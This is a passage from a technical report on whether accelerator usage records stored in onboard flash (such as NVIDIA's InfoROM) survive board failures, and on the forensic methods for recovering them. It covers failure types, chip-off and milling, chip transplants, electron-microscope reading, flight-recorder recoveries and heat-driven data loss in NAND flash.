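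Huawei Cloud advises doing nothing if services still run normally. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, but it means an honest operator could run an accelerator for months with a damaged record. An inspector would then find an accelerator in use without a usable history. The operator could not give the usual excuse that the board died and the log was lost with it, and the inspector might have trouble telling whether the damage was accidental or deliberate.

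The warning has several possible causes. In the forum thread *WARNING*, the owner of an RTX A5000 workstation card saw it while monitoring a machine-learning job, though the card had worked well the week before. Rebooting and reinstalling the driver didn't help, and the manufacturer eventually agreed to replace the card. A customer of Supermicro, a server maker, saw the same warning on all four GPUs in one server. Supermicro's solution was a newer driver, so the old driver had probably misread intact data. An inspector should try another driver version before concluding that a record is lost.

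Even real corruption may affect only a small part of the data. One wrong bit among thousands can make a checksum fail, and the driver's warning doesn't indicate how many bits are wrong. A laboratory that copied the raw contents of the chip could check each object separately, and might find that the black-box object is intact even though a configuration object is damaged. The laboratory would probably need NVIDIA's help to interpret the objects.

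Corrupted firmware is a related problem. In *How to reflash bricked RTX PRO 6000*, another forum thread, a user describes a workstation GPU that disappeared from nvidia-smi after some software froze. Its firmware version appeared as question marks, and turning the power off and on didn't help. The obvious repair is to write fresh firmware to the flash, but if the InfoROM is in the same chip, as it was on the GTX 1650 Super, a careless repair could erase the record the inspector wants. Copying the whole chip first would be safer.

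### Fire, water and breakage

Physical damage to a board can leave the flash chip intact, so a laboratory may still be able to remove and read it even if the board snaps or someone drills through the processor die. Water may short out a powered board or corrode its contacts, but it doesn't directly affect the charge sealed inside the chip. Fire is more dangerous because heat can drain that charge, depending on the temperature and how long it lasts.

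There is good evidence that breaking a chip doesn't always destroy its data. *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) describes a car's airbag controller, which stores crash data in a memory chip. The crash had damaged the chip so badly that nobody could read it electronically. The investigators recovered its full contents by imaging the charge in the memory cells with a scanning electron microscope. They then interpreted the data by hand and checked the result with separate crash-analysis software.

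The airbag chip is a fairly close parallel, since it was also a small nonvolatile memory on a circuit board. But its features were about 130 nanometers across, which is large by current standards. Newer flash often has smaller cells that hold less charge, so the same method might be harder or impossible on an accelerator's chip. The method also needs most of the silicon to be present, so it couldn't image a chip that an operator had ground to powder.

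### The failures compared

The table assumes the record was already in a flash chip on the board, separate from the die. "Documented" means a published source describes that failure or remedy. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the parts work.

| Failure | Effect on the stored record | What blocks access | What would restore access | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen firmware or lost connection | None, apart from data not yet written | The driver can't reach the GPU | Reset, reboot or power cycle; if that fails, a different server | Failure and remedy documented; effect on record inferred |
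| Failed resistor or power stage | Probably none | The die has no power | Replace the part, or power and read the flash chip separately | Resistor failure documented on Titan; the rest inferred |
| Failed connector or loose cable | None | No power or no data connection | Reseat or replace the connector | Failure documented; effect on record inferred |
| Failed high-bandwidth memory | None; it may gain new error entries | Often nothing, unless the GPU can't start | Ordinary query, or direct reading of the flash chip | Failure documented; effect on record inferred |
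| Dead die | None | The driver reads the InfoROM through the die | Read the flash chip on the board or by chip-off | Inferred |
| Surge that reaches the flash chip | Uncertain; the cells may outlast the circuits around them | The chip doesn't respond | Open the chip and measure the cells | Inferred |
| Corrupted InfoROM | Partly or wholly damaged, unless the warning is false | The driver doesn't use the contents | Try another driver, then copy and check the raw data | Failure and driver remedy documented; raw copy inferred |
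| Water | Probably none at first | Short circuits and corrosion | Clean and dry the board, or chip-off | Inferred |
| Fire | Depends on temperature and duration | Damaged board and chip, lost charge | Chip-off, if enough charge remains | Inferred |
| Broken memory chip | Lost only where the silicon is missing or badly damaged | No working electrical contacts | Electron microscopy | Documented for an airbag controller; inferred for accelerators |

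The record should survive in most of these cases. But the table doesn't show how common each failure is, which an inspector would also need to know to work out how many dead boards have readable records.

### The missing data on physical causes

No fleet study from 2025 or 2026 seems to sort permanently failed accelerators by physical cause. The later Delta paper comes closest, with brief reasons for six replacements. Other studies sort failures by symptom.

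Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs. Five involved NVLink, two were memory errors, two were GPUs falling off the bus and one was a GSP error. In two others, a server became unreachable, and the remaining five included problems such as slow performance. The recommended first response to the ten GPU errors with an Xid was to restart the program in two cases, reset the GPU in six and reboot the server in two. A fault that returned after a reboot could still have been permanent, but an Xid alone can't show whether the cause was a cracked joint, a bad resistor or the die.

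Lablup also reproduces ByteDance's breakdown of failures in clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. Memory errors made up 38.9 percent, and GPUs that disappeared from their servers made up 2 percent. Those shares include failures of every severity, so they can't fill in the table either.

Larger samples have the same problem. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) covers 10,693 A100s in three supercomputers, over nearly 68 million GPU-hours, but its data is on logged memory errors. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Even the lower figure is more than sixty times the rate at which Delta's engineers replaced A100s. The two rates almost certainly measure different things, and neither is broken down into failures of power parts, memory and dies.

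Hardware makers probably have better data. NVIDIA says customers usually have to run its field diagnostic, a detailed hardware test, before they can return a GPU. NVIDIA or its suppliers presumably examine at least some returned boards to find out what failed. A regulator could ask for those results, broken down by component.

There also seems to be no published attempt to read a stored record from a dead accelerator. Forensic research on GPUs has dealt with a different problem. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016), for instance, is about recovering images from a GPU's working memory. A direct test would not be very difficult. A laboratory could read the flash chips on a few dozen boards that a data center was about to discard and compare the recovered running times with the servers' logs.

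## How is memory read from a board that no longer works?

A laboratory that receives a dead board should begin with the steps that can't damage it. The laboratory can first collect copies of the record from other machines, then try to query the board through a management connection. If neither works, it can repair the fault or supply power from outside, read the storage chip on the board, or remove the chip and read it separately (chip-off). After that, it can move chips to a working board or examine the silicon under a microscope. The later steps can reach data that the earlier ones can't, but they are harder to undo.

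These methods come from work on phones, SSDs and aircraft flight recorders. How well they would work on accelerators is mostly inference, and the published prices are for other devices.

### Copies held elsewhere and remote queries

An inspector can collect copies of the usage records without using the board, because the server's log, the cluster's job database and anything the management controller saved are all on other hardware. This mostly takes staff time. The main risk is delay, because servers delete old logs automatically, so the inspector should ask for the copies on the day the operator reports the failure. The laboratory can then compare them with the board's own record.

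A query through the management controller takes almost as little effort. The board must have power and an intact connector, and reading the InfoROM's contents also requires a GPU that still responds. The query returns decoded values, not the raw memory, so it can miss anything NVIDIA doesn't make available this way.

If the board has an external root-of-trust chip, that chip might still respond when the GPU doesn't. It would probably report a hash of the firmware. The hash would suggest that the flash chip still works, but it wouldn't include the running time.

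### Why examiners copy the memory before repairing the board

Fukami (2024) writes in *Effective Mobile Forensics Through Exploiting the Memory Security*, a doctoral thesis on reading data from phones, that the most important principle of digital forensics is to keep evidence unaltered. Switching on a board can alter the evidence it holds.

On an NVIDIA GPU, a one-hour test with the driver loaded would add 3,600 seconds to the 18 million seconds of running time in the earlier example, an increase of only 0.02 percent. But the driver might also record new memory errors in the InfoROM during the test, and the operator could then argue that the laboratory had caused anything suspicious in the record.

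SSDs are riskier to switch on because their controllers move and erase data in the background. *Chip-Off NAND Data Recovery*, a guide by the US repair firm Rossmann Group, warns customers not to power on a failing drive. If the drive's internal tables are corrupted, its controller may discard data that the owner still needs.

Power can also cause physical damage. If a power stage has short-circuited, switching the board on again could repeat the surge that destroyed the die and spread it to other parts. A technician can check for a short circuit by measuring the resistance between the supply lines with the power off.

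For these reasons, examiners try to make an image, a complete copy of the memory, before they attempt anything else. They compute a hash of the image and do all later work on copies. Repairing a resistor is gentler on the hardware than attaching a reader to a small flash chip, but the repair is only useful once someone switches the board on, so a laboratory may prefer to read the chip first.

The laboratory needs to read the chip more than once, because a loose contact can corrupt bits on the way to the reader. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being misread, a single read of a one-megabyte chip, which has about 8.4 million bits, would contain about eight errors. If the laboratory reads the chip three times and takes the majority value for each bit, an error remains only where at least two reads were wrong. The chance of this is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per bit, or roughly one in 40,000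 for the whole chip.

That calculation assumes that errors are independent. This is reasonable for electrical noise, but a memory cell that has lost much of its charge may be misread every time. Bits that change between reads at the same few addresses suggest weak cells of this kind, while errors scattered differently in each read suggest a bad connection.

Repeated reads can be identical and still wrong. If one address line inside the chip is stuck, the reader will get the wrong block of data every time. One way to check for this is to compare the serial number in the data with the board's, and any firmware on the chip with NVIDIA's published version.

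### Repairing the fault or supplying power

Repairing the board lets an inspector read the InfoROM through the GPU as usual, but only if the die and its firmware still work. Repair suits failures like Titan's corroded resistors, where one cheap part disabled a board whose processor still worked.

To find a fault on an SSD, Rossmann Group powers the board from a bench supply and looks for hot components with a thermal camera. Technicians then replace the faulty capacitor or voltage regulator. The firm always tries this before chip-off, partly because a repaired controller can still decrypt the drive's data. It charges $450 to $600 to repair the board of an older SATA drive, and $900 to $1,200 for a faster NVMe drive.

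An accelerator would probably cost more to repair. A data-center GPU can draw hundreds of watts, needs powerful cooling and may work only in a particular kind of server. The laboratory would also need a circuit diagram, which makers don't usually publish. The main danger is a wrong diagnosis. If a short circuit elsewhere destroyed the original regulator, it may destroy the replacement too.

To read the memory, a laboratory can supply power to the flash chip alone, without finding out why the rest of the board failed.

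### Reading a NOR chip on the board

An accelerator's firmware, and probably its InfoROM, is stored in a small NOR flash chip. Most such chips are simple to read. A typical one has eight contacts, including power, ground, a clock and one data line in each direction. The examiner connects a reader to these contacts with a clip or fine probes. The reader sends a read command and a starting address, and the chip returns its contents in order, one bit per clock pulse. At ten million pulses a second, reading one megabyte takes less than a second.

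Only the flash chip has to work. The equipment is the same kind hobbyists use to repair PC firmware, so it should be a small part of the cost.

The usual problem is that the flash chip is still connected to other components. Power from the reader can leak into the GPU or the external root of trust, which may then start up and send its own signals on the same lines. The examiner can hold that part in reset, or lift one of the flash chip's legs to disconnect it. A reader set to 3.3 volts could damage a 1.8-volt chip. The reader can also erase the chip, so a careful examiner disables writing first.

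Phone examiners have a similar option, which Fukami places third on a five-level scale of extraction methods. They connect to test points on the circuit board to reach the memory directly or to use JTAG, a standard port for testing and debugging chips. JTAG normally works through the processor, so it wouldn't help with a dead die. Fukami adds that manufacturers often disable debugging ports on modern devices and keep their board layouts secret, which can make the right points hard to find.

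### Why NAND is harder to read

A raw copy of the NAND flash in an SSD is much less useful because the memory depends on a controller. The controller mixes each block of data with a fixed pattern, because long runs of identical bits make NAND less reliable. It adds error-correcting code and, for speed, spreads consecutive pieces of a file across several chips. It also writes changed data to a new place each time and keeps a map of where everything is.

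A cheap reader can copy all the chips, but Rossmann Group says the result looks like random noise. Before the laboratory can open any file, it has to remove the scrambling pattern, correct the errors, put the pieces in order and rebuild the map of where the data is stored. Commercial tools do some of this automatically, but only for controllers that the toolmakers have reverse-engineered. A 16-chip drive takes longer than a 4-chip drive.

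This matters less to an inspector for the accelerator board than for the server around it. The InfoROM is probably in NOR flash, whereas the full snapshots in Shavit's scheme would be on NAND drives. A management controller may store its logs on an eMMC, a package that contains NAND flash and its own controller. As long as the eMMC's controller works, the package returns data in the right order and the examiner doesn't have to reconstruct it.

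One advantage of NAND for investigators is that old data can remain in the cells after the controller marks it as deleted. In experiments on eMMCs, Fukami and other researchers sometimes recovered more than 99 percent of the data after running the device's own secure-erase command. An operator who cleared a management controller's log might therefore leave most of it behind.

### Removing the chip with heat or a milling cutter

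If an examiner can't get a clean read of the memory chip on the board, the next option is chip-off, which means removing the chip and reading it separately. Only the memory chip has to work. Many memory chips are attached by a grid of tiny solder balls underneath, which are out of reach. Small NOR chips more often have contacts along their edges, which makes them easier to remove.

The standard way to remove a memory chip from the board is to melt its solder. Rossmann Group warms the whole board from below and then directs hot air at the chip. The solder is fully liquid at 220 °C, and the firm aims for a peak of 245 °C. It raises the temperature by no more than 2 °C a second because heating the chip too quickly can crack the silicon. Moisture trapped inside the chip's package can also turn to steam and split the package.

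Heating a memory chip to remove it from the board can leave marks even when the removal succeeds. In *Chip-Off by Matter Subtraction*, Billard and Vidonne show a phone's memory chip that lost its label under infrared heating and whose grid of solder balls became wavy, though they could still read it. Solder balls sometimes stay behind on the board, and the examiner then has to replace them. Sometimes glue holds the chip in place after the solder has melted, and further heating is more likely to destroy the data than to free the chip. Heat also increases the number of bits that are read incorrectly.

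Billard and Vidonne instead cut away the board and leave the chip. They measure the chip's position, draw its outline on the back of the board and turn the board over. A milling machine then removes the board in layers as thin as 0.05 millimeters until the solder balls appear. The cutter has to be exactly perpendicular to the board, because even a slight tilt can drive it into the chip.

Milling takes about half an hour for a flat board and an hour for one bent in a helicopter crash. Infrared removal is often quicker, but cleaning the chip and replacing its solder balls take up the time saved. Billard and Vidonne used milling in about fifty real cases and had trouble with one, a BlackBerry phone from a drug investigation. The milling worked, but the data turned out to be encrypted, and the password wasn't enough to decrypt it because the key also depended on other parts of the motherboard.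 Since milling destroys the board, an examiner should find out whether the data is encrypted before starting.

It may be possible to reuse a chip removed with heat, since Billard and Vidonne list being able to solder it back on as an advantage over milling. Rossmann Group, however, treats chip-off as irreversible and won't return a drive to service afterward. The firm charges $1,200 to $1,500 for chip-off on a SATA drive and up to $2,500 on an NVMe drive. Much of that pays for reconstructing NAND data, so reading a small NOR chip should cost less, before adding the cost of handling it as legal evidence.

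### Moving chips to a working board

Some chips can't usefully be read alone. Modern phones, for example, encrypt their storage with keys that depend on other chips, so an examiner with a broken phone may have to move several chips to a working board of the same model. Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic recovery via chip-transplantation in samsung smartphones*, tested which chips have to move together.

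The researchers used three Galaxy Z Flip3 phones and three Galaxy S21 Ultra phones. In both models the RAM is stacked on the processor, and a separate secure chip helps to unlock the stored data. Of the six scenarios they ran, four simulated damage to the secure chip, the processor or the RAM, and two tested replacement chips. The researchers removed and reattached chips with hot air at 360 °C.

| What the researchers did | What happened |
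|---|---|
| Removed the secure chip from a phone with a pattern lock | The phone started but didn't accept the correct pattern |
| Removed the secure chip from a phone with no lock | The phone stayed on a startup message and couldn't save data |
| Fitted the secure chip from another phone of the same model | The new chip communicated normally, but the correct pattern still failed |
| Damaged the processor with heat | Current stayed near 0.3 amperes instead of varying as in a normal start |
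| Damaged the RAM with heat | The symptoms were similar to those of a damaged processor |
| Replaced the damaged RAM | The phone worked normally |

Song and colleagues conclude that the processor, the flash and the original secure chip must all be moved to the new board, whether or not the owner had set a lock. The RAM can be replaced, which also worked on a Google Pixel 3 XL. They found gentler repairs too, such as running a fine wire around a damaged contact on the Z Flip3 to reconnect the secure chip.

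The study reports a result for each scenario but no overall success rate. The researchers didn't move the complete set of chips to another board in any of the six scenarios, so the results don't show how often a full transplant works. The chips also worked until the researchers damaged them in a controlled way, whereas a real crash or fire might damage several at once.

The RAM result wouldn't apply to a data-center GPU. The GPU's high-bandwidth memory is sealed in the same package as the die, so a repair shop can't simply replace it. If the die has failed and the encryption key was inside it, a transplant won't recover the data.

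A transplant could also help if the InfoROM isn't encrypted. The laboratory could write its copy of the flash chip's contents to a blank chip of the same type and solder that chip to a working board. NVIDIA's ordinary software might then decode the running time and error history, and the original chip would stay unchanged. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a data-center GPU. It could fail if the GPU compares the identity in the flash with one stored permanently in the die.

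The donor board would be the main expense. Rossmann Group puts a donor SSD at $40 to $300, while a data-center GPU can cost tens of thousands of dollars. But the laboratory would replace only the donor's flash chip and could put the original chip back afterward.

### Examining the silicon under a microscope

If the memory chip no longer responds, the remaining option is to open it and measure the charge in its cells with a scanning electron microscope. This method doesn't require the board or the chip's own circuits to work. However, the cells must still hold their charge, and the examiner has to remove the packaging and much of the silicon without disturbing that charge.

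Fukami places this method, called micro read, at the top of the five-level scale but doesn't consider it practical for phones, because modern memory is too small and dense. It also needs a specialized laboratory with equipment for opening chips. No prices seem to have been published.

The recovery of crash data from a broken airbag chip shows that the method can work on small, older memory. An accelerator's NOR chip is somewhere between the airbag chip and a phone's storage. It probably has smaller cells than the former, but far fewer of them than the latter. The GTX 1650 Super's 16-kilobyte InfoROM holds about 131,000 bits, compared with about eight trillion in a one-terabyte drive. An examiner who knew where the InfoROM was on the silicon would need to image only a tiny area.

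Preparation techniques are also improving. In 2023, Fukami and a colleague thinned the back of a phone's processor to less than 10 micrometers, over an area of more than 100 square millimeters, while it was still working on its circuit board, which gave them access to the circuits of a live chip. This suggests that careful thinning need not destroy what is underneath, although they did not read stored charge.

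### Flight recorders from three aircraft accidents

Air accident investigators have used several of these steps on badly damaged electronics and published the details. The fullest account is the Egyptian Aircraft Accident Investigation Directorate's *Final Report* (2024) on EgyptAir Flight 804, which crashed into the Mediterranean on 19 May 2016. The report describes how investigators repaired the aircraft's flight data recorder and cockpit voice recorder.

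Each recorder's memory was in an armored unit that had broken away from the rest of the recorder. In Cairo, investigators opened the data recorder's unit and dried the memory board at 60 °C for eight hours. They then trimmed the torn cable and measured the resistance between its contacts to check for a short circuit, which could damage the stored data, but found none.

Next, they connected the memory board to a "golden chassis", a recorder of the same model that they knew worked. The download failed, and it failed again with a different download tool and with a new cable. The same equipment could read a working memory unit, so the fault had to be on the board from the aircraft.

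The resistance at one contact was 778 kilohms, but the manufacturer, Honeywell, gave a value of 277. Honeywell's circuit diagram showed that this contact led to a chip that handles memory addresses. Under a microscope, the investigators saw that more than half of the chip's solder joints had cracked. They decided further work was too risky without specialist equipment and sent the board to the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

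X-rays at the BEA showed that all of the chip's joints had cracked and nothing else nearby was damaged. Specialists there resoldered the joints by hand, then checked the beginning of every data block to make sure the address lines worked. They could then download the recording.

The voice recorder had two memory boards. One passed its electrical tests, so the BEA read its memory chips in place through a connector and used its own software to rebuild an audio file. The other had a short circuit, which remained after ten hours in an ultrasonic alcohol bath. The BEA found two cracked chips and a broken resistor on it. It dried the board for about 40 hours at 90 °C, replaced those parts and eight others that had scratched surfaces, and then read both boards on a golden chassis.

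None of these repairs involved replacing a memory chip. The crash had broken the parts that carry addresses and data to and from the memory, much as a failed die makes an intact InfoROM inaccessible.

The investigators also had fault messages that the aircraft had automatically sent to the ground, including smoke warnings at 00:26 and 00:27. The repaired data recorder showed the same warnings at 00:26:14 and 00:27:00. The two records agreed even though they reached the investigators by different routes, and an inspector would hope to find the same agreement between an InfoROM and a server's log.

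Both recordings ended before the aircraft hit the water. The last valid flight data was from 00:29:45 and the audio stopped at 00:29:54, but Greek radar showed the aircraft turning at 00:31:04. Recovering the recordings in full also didn't settle the cause. The Egyptian investigators blamed explosive material near the forward galley, while a BEA study assumed an oxygen-fed fire that began in the copilot's mask storage box.

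Air India Flight 171, which crashed at Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, carried two flight recorders. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025), as quoted by The Week (2025), the forward recorder's memory module was in good condition. Investigators mounted it on a golden chassis and downloaded about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio. They couldn't download data from the rear recorder by conventional means, and when they opened its memory module they found extensive damage to the memory card.

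The bureau may since have tried more invasive methods on that card. James (2026) reports that India told its Supreme Court on 18 November that the final report was due in two to three weeks (*Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*).

The recorders on Jeju Air Flight 2216, which crashed at Muan, South Korea, on 29 December 2024, never stored data from the last minutes of the flight, so no repair or microscope could recover it. South Korea's transport ministry said both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash (Fortune, 2025). The investigators' preliminary report gives the gap as four minutes and seven seconds, according to Good Morning America.

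A leading theory in January 2025 was that the aircraft had lost all electrical power.

AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* notes that the aircraft's position broadcasts stopped at the same time, which fits this theory. If an accelerator's record ends abruptly, an inspector could similarly check whether other equipment on the same power supply shows an interruption at that moment.

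Accelerator boards lack the protection of flight recorders. The EgyptAir memory boards were coated in silicone and surrounded by insulation and heat-absorbing powder, inside a strong metal case. The cable was designed to break outside the case so that less force and heat would reach the memory. An accelerator's flash chip sits on an open circuit board, so it would probably fare much worse than a flight recorder's memory in a fire or violent impact. However, most accelerators fail in a rack from an electrical or software fault, which does far less physical damage than a plane crash.

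The investigators also had help that an inspector may lack. Honeywell had published a recovery procedure for accident investigators and fitted its data recorder with a spare connector for downloads after a crash. It also supplied reference measurements and circuit diagrams. Even so, the Egyptian report says few investigation agencies can recover data from severely damaged devices, and those that can have the expertise only for specific devices. A laboratory working on accelerators would need similar documents from NVIDIA or another maker, a working board of each model, and practice on boards whose data isn't needed.

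## How much do heat, water, age and wear damage stored data?

Heat, age and wear all help charge leak out of memory cells until some bits are read incorrectly. Before a laboratory reads a chip, the board may have spent months in storage or been in a fire, and removing the chip with hot air also heats it. Water and breakage mostly damage the connections around the cells. A small record in NOR flash should survive years on a shelf and a few minutes at soldering temperature, but logs on a heavily used SSD may not survive either.

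### How a flash cell holds and loses charge

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer that traps electrons. In the older design, this layer is a conductor called a floating gate, with an insulating oxide above and below it. The chip writes to a cell by applying short high-voltage pulses, which push electrons through the oxide. The trapped electrons raise the voltage at which the transistor switches on, called the threshold voltage. To read the cell, the chip applies a reference voltage that lies between the threshold voltages for two charge levels and checks whether the transistor switches on.

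A cell that stores one bit needs two charge levels. A cell that stores two bits needs four, so the levels are closer together and a smaller loss of charge changes the stored value. Many current SSDs store three or four bits per cell, which takes eight or sixteen levels.

Stored electrons slowly escape through the oxide whether or not the chip has power. Rewriting speeds up the leak because every cycle of erasing and writing leaves stray electrons in the oxide. Luo, Ghose and colleagues explain in *HeatWatch*, a study of flash reliability, that these electrons can form paths through which the stored charge escapes. Heat also speeds up the leak by making electrons more mobile.

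The raw bit error rate is the share of stored bits that are read incorrectly before any correction. NAND chips always have some errors, so their controllers store an error-correcting code with the data. A typical code for two-bit cells can repair at most 40 wrong bits in each kilobyte, a raw bit error rate of about 0.49 percent.

### Converting heat into years of storage

Engineers can't wait ten years to find out whether a chip keeps its data for ten years. They heat the chip for a shorter time and convert the result with Arrhenius's law, which originally described how chemical reactions speed up with temperature:

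storage time = heating time × exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T_storage − 1/T_heating)]

Both temperatures are in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and k is the Boltzmann constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Eₐ is the activation energy, the energy an electron needs to escape. The higher the activation energy, the more the leak speeds up as temperature rises.

Fukami, Ghose and colleagues (2017) apply the formula to chip removal in *Improving the reliability of chip-off forensic analysis of NAND flash memory devices*. They use an activation energy of 1.1 electronvolts (eV), a standard value for planar NAND, which has a single layer of cells. Their standard removal takes two minutes at 250 °C, or 523.15 kelvins. For storage at 25 °C (298.15 kelvins), Eₐ/k is about 12,765 and the difference between the reciprocals of the temperatures is 0.0014425, so the exponent is 18.41. The exponential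 is about 99 million, so two minutes of heating is equivalent to 199 million minutes, or about 380 years, of storage at 25 °C.

The equivalent storage time at 20 °C is about 780 years. Fukami and colleagues give 833 years for room temperature, and rounding in the constants could explain the difference. One hour at 150 °C is equivalent to about 35 years at 25 °C.

### What removal heat did to two NAND chips

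Taken literally, these figures suggest that removing a chip with heat would destroy its data. Fukami and colleagues tested this on two new planar NAND chips, Chip A and Chip B, from different manufacturers. Both stored two bits per cell and had features 20 to 24 nanometers across.

The researchers rewrote some blocks of cells 10 times and others 300, 1,000, 2,500 or 4,000 times, then filled them with random data. Makers typically rate such chips for 3,000 rewrite cycles. Rewriting a whole chip twice a day for three years would take about 2,190 cycles. The researchers read the data immediately, after one day, and then weekly for four weeks. They also heated the chips to 250 °C for two minutes with a heat gun and read them again. They did this immediately, one week or four weeks after writing the data.

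The table gives the share of pages that were unreadable after four weeks. A page is a unit of 4 to 16 kilobytes, and it counts as unreadable if any kilobyte in it has more errors than the error-correcting code can repair. Read-retry, in the last column, rereads the chip at different voltages. Only Chip B supported it.

| Rewrite cycles | Chip A, no heat | Chip B, no heat | Chip A, heated | Chip B, heated | Chip B, heated, best read-retry mode |
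|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 0% | 0% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 15.9% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 49.5% |
| 4,000 | 91.9% | 0.0065% | 100% | 100% | 90.6% |

Without heat, every page was still readable after four weeks of storage at 1,000 cycles or fewer. The two chips differed greatly at 4,000 cycles, which is beyond their rated life. With heat, pages failed after much less wear. Nearly every page survived heating at 10 cycles, but at 300 cycles, a tenth of the rated life, about 84 percent of pages on each chip failed.

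That 84 percent overstates how much information the heat destroyed. The raw bit error rate at 300 cycles was 0.56 percent on Chip A and 0.50 percent on Chip B, just above the 0.49 percent that the code could repair, so more than 99 percent of the bits were still correct. If errors were random, a 32-bit number such as NVIDIA's running time would have about an 85 percent chance of having no wrong bits at an error rate of 0.5 percent. An inspector who needs one number from a small record can therefore do better than someone trying to recover a whole drive.

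Errors grew fastest at the start of storage. On Chip A at 300 cycles, they rose more than sixfold in the first week, by 15 percent in the second and by 8 percent in the third. Fukami and colleagues advise examiners to extract data as soon as possible after they receive a device. But if a board waits a month for an examiner, much of the early damage will already have happened.

### Recovering leaked data with read-retry

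Charge leakage mostly moves cells downward. On Chip A, 0.20 percent of the cells at the second-highest of the four levels had fallen to the level below after four weeks, compared with 0.02 percent after one day. Very few cells moved up. A whole group of cells can therefore drift downward and still be distinct from the group below, and the chip misreads them only because its reference voltages haven't moved with them.

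Read-retry takes advantage of this by reading the chip again at shifted reference voltages. Fukami and colleagues tried Chip B's two read-retry modes, which the maker had not documented. On heated data at 1,000 cycles, the ordinary read had an error rate of 1.5 percent. One mode reduced this to 0.17 percent and the other to 0.082 percent, well within what the code could repair. The better mode made every page readable at up to 1,000 cycles and about half at 2,500.

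On unheated data, both modes usually gave more errors than an ordinary read because they shifted the voltages further than the charge had moved. An examiner should therefore try every mode and use the error-correcting code to find out which reading is right. This requires a chip that accepts the commands for these modes. Fukami reports that by 2024 device makers were using fewer bare NAND chips and more packages that combine the memory with a controller. The controller may not let an examiner choose the voltages.

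### Removal temperature in 259 real cases

Practicing examiners rarely see losses as large as those in the heated chips. *Chip-off Success Rate Analysis Comparing Temperature and Chip Type* (Ence, Runs Through and Cantrell, 2019) covers 259 chips removed from damaged or locked phones at a police-supported laboratory in Utah between 2016 and 2018. Examiners removed the chips with infrared heat and could not read 14 of them, about 5 percent.

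The average removal temperature was 221.63 °C for the readable chips and 221.60 °C for the unreadable ones. The difference was far from statistically significant, although 14 failures from one laboratory are too few to reveal a small effect. An examiner can also ruin a chip by removing it with too little heat, which can tear off its contacts, or by damaging it while scraping away the glue that held it to the board.

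These results are compatible with the experiment. The study recorded whether examiners could read a chip, not how many bits were wrong. Most of the chips appear to have been eMMCs, whose built-in controllers correct errors before the examiner sees the data. The average temperature was also almost 30 °C lower than in the experiment, which would cut the aging per minute to about a quarter, according to the formula. The study didn't record how worn each chip was, and in the experiment wear determined whether a chip lost almost nothing or almost everything.

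### Why the formula and the experiment disagree

Based on the formula, Fukami and colleagues had expected the heat to cause far more errors than it did. They estimated that 833 years of storage would cause more than 100,000 times as many errors as one day. When they heated freshly written data at 1,000 cycles, errors rose 432-fold on Chip A and 17-fold on Chip B. They compared the effect of heat with the growth of errors in ordinary storage and concluded that the heat had done as much damage as about two to five years at room temperature.

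One likely reason is that a single activation energy can't describe every way charge escapes. Ence and colleagues cite earlier work on planar NAND that identified three mechanisms and predicted a chip's lifetime best by modeling each one separately. An activation energy that fits the main mechanism at moderate temperatures may be too high for the mechanism that dominates at 250 °C. The heat gun may also have taken time to bring the silicon to full temperature.

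A small change in the activation energy greatly changes the result. The table compares 1.1 eV with 0.8 eV. The lower value gives about two and a half years for the removal heat, which fits the experimental estimate.

| Exposure | Equivalent at 25 °C with 1.1 eV | Equivalent at 25 °C with 0.8 eV |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours at 60 °C | 30 days | 9 days |
| 40 hours at 90 °C | 10 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 hour at 150 °C | 35 years | 1.1 years |
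| 2 minutes at 220 °C | 86 years | 10 months |
| 2 minutes at 250 °C | 380 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 hour at 220 °C | 2,600 years | 25 years |

The estimate of two to five years is weakly supported. Fukami and colleagues extrapolated it from the growth in errors between the first and fourth weeks of storage, which was a factor of 1.43 on both chips. They seem to have assumed that errors would keep accumulating steadily, but the growth was already slowing.

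Luo and colleagues found that the threshold voltage falls in proportion to the logarithm of storage time, so each tenfold increase in time lowers it by about the same amount. Going from four weeks to 833 years is an increase of about 11,000 times, or roughly four tenfold increases, so centuries of storage may do much less harm than the number of years suggests. They also fitted error rates with a curve in which each fourfold increase in time multiplies the errors by a constant. If that constant were 1.43, the 38-fold average rise that heat caused on Chip B would correspond to about 25,000 years of storage.

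That figure is no more believable than the estimate of two years. Inspectors can't tell from three weeks of measurements how many years of storage equal two minutes of heat, so they should rely on the measured error rates and the number of unreadable pages, and treat the equivalent ages as rough guides.

### Does 3D NAND behave differently?

Most new SSDs use 3D NAND, which stacks cells in dozens of layers or more. Its cells usually store charge in an insulating layer, called a charge trap, instead of a floating gate. According to slides for data-recovery technicians from the Flash Memory Summit (2017), heat speeds up charge loss in both planar and 3D chips, and the loss depends on earlier use.

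*Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018) describes fast charge loss in 3D chips within seconds of writing, which planar chips don't show to the same degree. This early loss ends long before an inspector arrives, but the slower loss that follows still matters. In tests of 160 3D chips with three or four bits per cell, *STAR* (2025) attributes up to 48 percent of all bit errors to charge loss during storage.

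Charge in 3D NAND can also escape sideways, because all the cells in a vertical string share one charge-trap layer and electrons can drift along it into a neighboring cell. Saikia and Mahapatra (2022), in *A physical model for long term data retention characteristics in 3D NAND*, modeled this drift together with the ordinary leak into the transistor, using measurements at 90 °C and 200 °C. Both got faster with heat. The sideways drift was greatest when a charged cell sat between two erased ones, so two cells with the same charge and temperature history can lose different amounts.

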